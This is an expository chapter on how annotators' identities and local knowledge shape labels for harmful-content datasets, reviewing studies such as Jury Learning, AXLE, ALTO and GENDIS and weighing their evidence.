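Some of what annotators need to know is too local to put in a checklist. Desmond Patton and colleagues study tweets by young people with ties to Chicago gangs, hoping that outreach workers can step in before an online quarrel becomes a shooting. Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, describe how the project hired two young men, one Black and one Latino, who had left gangs.

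The men explained what 185 tweets meant. They knew that a clapping-hands emoji could refer to shooting someone, and that people sometimes called marijuana by the name of a person they claimed to have killed. At first they left much of this out because they didn't think of it as expertise and couldn't tell which parts an outsider would miss, so the team had them go through tweets with people who didn't know the area. A company that hires annotators for their local knowledge may learn little of what they know if it asks only for labels.

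The team used the men's explanations to build software that identifies parts of speech. It was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 81.5% for a standard Twitter tool. The team had designed the new software for these particular tweets, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the two men's help.

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared local people with outsiders more directly. Two African American Chicagoans, one of them an outreach worker, and two social work students labelled 1,851 tweets that contained pictures. The table shows how often each person applied each label, as a percentage of tweets.

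| Annotator | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 2.9 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| Second student | 4.8 | 15.3 | 17.2 |
| First Chicagoan | 13.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| Second Chicagoan | 20.3 | 11.8 | 12.3 |

The Chicagoans labelled far more tweets as aggressive than the students did. In about 95% of the disagreements over this label, the Chicagoans had chosen it and the students had not. Many of these tweets showed hand gestures. The Chicagoans explained in interviews that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows loyalty to it, while "throwing down" the sign is an insult. They also recognised a handmade card as one sent from prison, and a set of drawn faces as local rappers who had been killed.

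Local knowledge doesn't always make labels more lenient. Patton and colleagues suggest that the Chicagoans may have been cautious because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, while the students may have avoided a label that fits a stereotype of young Black men. The pattern was reversed for pictures of joints. When the groups disagreed about substance use in these tweets, the students had nearly always chosen the label.

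One student was African American and the other White, and both rarely chose "aggression". This fits the finding from larger experiments that race is a poor guide to what an annotator knows. But with only four annotators, personal habits could explain much of the difference between the groups, which had also prepared differently. The students had weeks of training, including an overview of gang rivalries. The team deliberately gave the Chicagoans no definition of aggression, because it wanted to learn theirs. The Chicagoans labelled quickly and later admitted to some mistakes. No one checked the labels against what happened afterwards. The study therefore shows that the students missed meanings, but not how many of the extra "aggression" labels were right, which matters a great deal if police ever use such software.

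Given 50 tweets, a program could predict much better than chance which other pictures the groups would disagree about. Because local experts' time is scarce, a project could send them only those pictures and leave the rest to trained outsiders.

### Questions about annotators

Anyone reusing the Chicago labels would need to know who made them, and a datasheet has little space for that. Díaz and colleagues (2022) proposed *CrowdWorkSheets*, a list of questions for dataset makers about their annotators. The questions follow a project from start to finish:

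- **The task.** Which parts of it are subjective, and what do the makers assume about the annotators?
- **The people.** Whose perspectives should the labels include, and did the makers look for those people? Are the communities that a model may affect among the annotators?
- **The working conditions.** Which platform did the makers use, what did they pay, and how could annotators raise concerns?
- **The analysis.** How did the makers judge quality, and did they look for patterns in disagreement?
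- **The release.** Could the labels go out of date, and what would change them?

Before hiring anyone, the company with 10,000 posts would have to write down whether it wanted annotators who know how lesbians use "dyke". The main benefit of the list is that the company can find a gap while it is still easy to fix. Once the labels exist, the company can only use its answers to warn other people about the gap.

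The questions don't specify what counts as a good answer, and a company could truthfully write that it had considered no particular community. The answers, like positionality statements, also provide little information about how annotators understood the categories.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues (2022) proposed *Jury Learning*, which lets developers decide openly whose labels count. Majority voting also favours some people's views, but the developer never has to choose whose.

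The method needs a dataset that records each annotator's answers and some background information about them. A model learns to predict how each annotator would label a new post. The developer then specifies a jury, such as 12 people of whom six are women and four are Black. The software draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their answers and averages them. It repeats this process many times and reports the median result.

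Suppose the scale runs from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very toxic), and a platform removes posts that score 2 or more. For the post about the Dyke March, the model predicts that lesbian annotators would give an average score of 0.5 and other annotators 2.5. A 12-member jury with two lesbians would score the post at (2 × 0.5 + 10 × 2.5) / 12, or about 2.2, so the platform would remove it. With six lesbians on the jury, the score would be 1.5 and the post would stay up.

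When Gordon and colleagues asked online moderators to choose juries, their choices changed 14% of the software's decisions. The composition of a jury clearly matters, but this figure doesn't measure whether the new decisions were better.

Because the model learns each person's habits, it does not have to assume that all lesbians think alike, but it still needs enough lesbian annotators in the data. The jurors never see the post. The software predicts their votes from what they wrote about other posts, and they can't explain a vote or object to it. A real lesbian annotator could tell the company that its rule on slurs was wrong, which may be more useful than six predicted votes. The developer also decides who sits on the jury, so a company could choose one that approves of its existing policy and describe the result as the community's view.

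### Asking annotators where they stand

A form that records an annotator's gender once can't show when her gender affected a label. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to find out. Thirty crowdworkers stated their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and noted how each had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary and one for a luxury skin cream. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with parts of their identity, and explained the connection.

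The part of a worker's identity that was relevant changed with the text. One Black woman tagged her gender when she objected to the job advertisement's mention of a male-dominated executive team. She tagged her ethnicity for the skin cream advertisement because she thought it treated darker skin as inferior. Some workers also changed their minds. Another Black woman first rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude people who had learned the language perfectly.

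The tags were less reliable than the explanations. The same woman wrote that the price of the cream might make poorer people feel excluded, but she tagged her gender, so a developer who kept only the tags would have misunderstood her.

Arzberger and colleagues had no comparison group, so their study can't show how much the extra steps changed the ratings. They chose two texts with obvious gender cues and did not train a model. The study provides good evidence of what some annotators can explain when asked, but weaker evidence of what a company would gain from asking.

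### AXLE and the effect of a conversation beforehand

In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) used a comparison group to test AXLE, a procedure that gets annotators to recall relevant experience before they label anything. An annotator first reads a short story, for example about a town meeting on housing for migrants. A chatbot then asks up to five questions about the annotator's own life, and an AI model turns the answers into a first-person account of at least 120 words, which the annotator can consult while labelling.

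In the trial, 60 people went through AXLE and 44 did not. Each person labelled 10 of 30 invented posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale of harm. The researchers wrote posts that contained no slurs and that people with different backgrounds would probably read differently, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

| Measure | Without AXLE | With AXLE |
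|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating (1 to 5) | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Variety of labels per post (entropy, in bits) | 1.88 | 2.05 |
| Agreement (alpha) | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| Reasons that drew on the annotator's own position | 20.8% | 50.8% |

Entropy measures how widely answers are spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of annotators who chose each option. H is 0 if everyone chooses the same option and about 2.32 if the answers are spread evenly over all five. The labels were already varied, and AXLE made them somewhat more varied.

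The last row comes from 240 reasons written by 24 of the participants. It counts those based on personal experience, group membership, or a way of talking that the annotator recognised. Reasons based only on the literal wording fell from 40.8% to 12.5%. Annotators were no more hesitant, and in most cases they still committed to one reading.

For the posts about gender, AXLE hardly changed the average harm rating, but the variety of labels rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits. Apparently some annotators gave higher ratings and others gave lower ones. A majority vote would hide most of this change, so a company that planned to keep only the majority label would have little reason to use AXLE.

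People who answered at random would produce close to the maximum variety, so more variety isn't good in itself. Munir and colleagues argue that carelessness doesn't explain the increase, because participants gave reasons just as long with AXLE as without it. But they did not compare the labels with the views of the wider public, so they can't show that the more varied labels reflect real differences of opinion more accurately. Agreement fell for religion and gender but rose slightly for immigration, which more than half of the participants labelled.

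The researchers call the study preliminary and give several reasons for caution. They picked unusually contested posts, so AXLE would probably have less effect on ordinary ones. People who have just discussed their lives may also guess that the researchers want to hear about their lives. In five of the 12 accounts that the team checked, the AI model had added something that the conversation did not support. Two of the 12 people ended all ten of their reasons with the same sentence.

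Personal experience is also different from knowing a society's history. Another of the posts read, "Demographic change at this pace isn't natural. Someone is choosing this." It echoes the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing White populations. A migrant who has never heard of the theory may find the post unpleasant without knowing why others find it threatening. A sentence in the guidelines could explain why and would be much cheaper than AXLE, but the trial did not compare the two.

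### The burden on annotators

These methods are also hard on some workers. A man interviewed for *Label from Somewhere* found it emotional to remember how he had tried to fit in as a child, and a White woman felt guilty about her advantages. Some people wrote almost nothing, which the researchers interpret as a choice not to get involved. Several AXLE participants described discrimination or an insecure immigration status.

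Details of annotators' social histories could identify them more easily than the demographic facts that singled out some annotators in an earlier experiment. Annotators should therefore be able to skip questions about their histories without losing pay. A company could also keep the answers private and publish only the labels, though other researchers would then learn less.

The people who know most about a kind of abuse are often its targets, so annotators hired for that knowledge have to read insults aimed at people like themselves. Training and breaks may help, but showing them fewer posts is a more direct remedy. The Chicago program for predicting disagreement could do this by sending experts only the posts where their judgment is most likely to matter.

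The cost per label depends on how many posts each annotator labels. AXLE added about 11 minutes per person, or roughly three Canadian dollars at the study's rates. That adds 30 cents a label for someone who labels ten posts, and less than a cent for someone who labels 500. In *Label from Somewhere*, workers spent an average of 32 minutes on two short texts, at a cost of about £4.80 per worker, but part of that time went on an introduction they would need only once.

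### Speaking for a group

Recruiting annotators by identity can make them spokespeople for their group. In *Label from Somewhere*, one Black woman thought the skin cream advertisement insulted people with dark skin. Another said its promise of "flawless fairness" made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. A project that hired only one of them would have recorded her answer as the view of Black women.

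Hiring a few more annotators doesn't fully solve this. In *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society*, Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues (2023) had three New Zealanders, one of them Māori, judge how computer-generated texts portrayed Māori, Pacific and White people. All three were men, so no Māori women took part. They were also all aged 20 to 40 with at least a master's degree, yet they agreed on only 96 of 285 texts. Under a majority vote, the other two could have overruled the Māori annotator on every remaining text.

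The two young men in Chicago sometimes contradicted each other as well. Frey and colleagues kept both readings because they wanted to know what a post could mean to different people. They had hired the men for what they knew about gangs and social media, and asked them to explain it. Other people can check or dispute an explanation, but not a bare label from someone who is supposed to represent a community.

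### Letting annotators change the definitions

Annotators can also help write the guidelines. For *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) hired seven Americans to label 11,973 news comments for qualities such as respect and moral outrage. During training, the annotators discussed examples and helped revise the definitions. Afterwards they met a researcher every week to talk about difficult comments. The annotators in Sofia, who had to sort faces into seven undefined ethnicities, had no such influence over their client's list.

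At a starting wage of $15 an hour, annotation cost about $1.50 a comment before bonuses and agency fees. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues report higher agreement than traditional methods achieve, but some of that agreement may come from annotators who talk every week picking up one another's mistakes. For race and gender labels, it would be safer to hold the discussions while the definitions are still changing, then have annotators work separately.

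### Datasets from Africa, the Middle East and India

Two datasets from late 2026 combine several of these ideas. For *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) worked with civil society groups in Jordan, French-speaking West Africa and Kenya to collect online abuse of women and gender minorities. The dataset contains 3,022 posts in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. *ALTO* adopts the United Nations' framework of gender-based violence, as Abercrombie and colleagues had urged dataset makers to do. For each language, two women from the region labelled the posts, and a third, who had experience of research on gendered disinformation, settled disagreements.

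Early discussions showed that the guidelines didn't cover posts that insult a man with a slur for women. The annotators and researchers decided that such a post refers to gender but usually isn't violence against women, unless the slur is so extreme that it would distress women who read it. They then relabelled the earlier posts.

The team trained a model on ALTO and some older data, and compared it with GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI content moderation model. The table shows how often each model flagged abusive posts and how often it flagged harmless posts that mentioned gender.

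| Language | Abusive posts flagged, OpenAI model | Abusive posts flagged, new model | Harmless posts flagged, OpenAI model | Harmless posts flagged, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 62% | 84% | 12% | 59% |
| French | 68% | 88% | 54% | 79% |
| Swahili | 39% | 82% | 19% | 75% |

The new model found much more abuse, but it also flagged most of the harmless posts about gender. One used "go facile", West African slang for a promiscuous woman, in a reclaimed way. The annotators had recognised the reclaimed use, but the model did not learn to. A separate model for Arabic did better, flagging 80% of the abusive posts and 23% of the harmless ones. So some of the false alarms came from training one model on three languages, and may be weak evidence about the labels.

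In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected 9,600 YouTube comments from popular channels in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Three annotators from each country first decided whether a comment referred to gender, and then whether the reference was negative, positive or neutral. Most sexism datasets use the same "not sexist" label for praise of women and for comments that don't mention gender, so they can't be used to measure how often people mention gender harmlessly. In a random sample, about 30% of the Indian comments referred to gender, and most such references in the three countries were neutral or positive.

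Annotators' agreement on whether a comment was negative, positive or neutral was 0.83 in India, 0.72 in Kenya and only 0.49 in Nigeria. The Nigerians often disagreed about phrases such as "man must hustle", which may be a plain remark or a rule about how men should behave. Koch and colleagues publish the individual answers and warn that other local panels could reasonably have labelled the comments differently. They recruited annotators through professional networks, and the panels did not know every language in the comments. Three people can't represent India, but they can spot local meanings that annotators from elsewhere would miss.

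A small model trained on these labels scored 0.67 out of 1 at telling negative, positive and neutral references apart. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, scored 0.64 without training on them. When the researchers trained the small model on labels from two countries and tested it on the third, its score fell to 0.47. This is good evidence that labels from one country are a poor substitute for labels from another.

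### Whether the models are better

Neither project compared its annotators with outsiders. Any competent Swahili speaker might have improved the Swahili model, regardless of gender or region. The tests also treat the local panel's labels as correct, so a model trained on that panel's other labels has an advantage over one that wasn't. The results show that the models learned to imitate the panels, but not that women in Kenya would be happier with the moderation.

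In a 2016 comparison, Waseem found that classifiers trained on activists' labels outperformed those trained on crowdworkers' labels. This does not prove that the activists' labels were more accurate, because software learns consistent labels more easily, whether or not they are right.

A fairer test would have local people and outsiders label the same posts under the same guidelines, and would also give half of each group a page of social history. Researchers could train a model on each of the four sets of labels, then ask local people who had not labelled any posts which model's mistakes they minded least.
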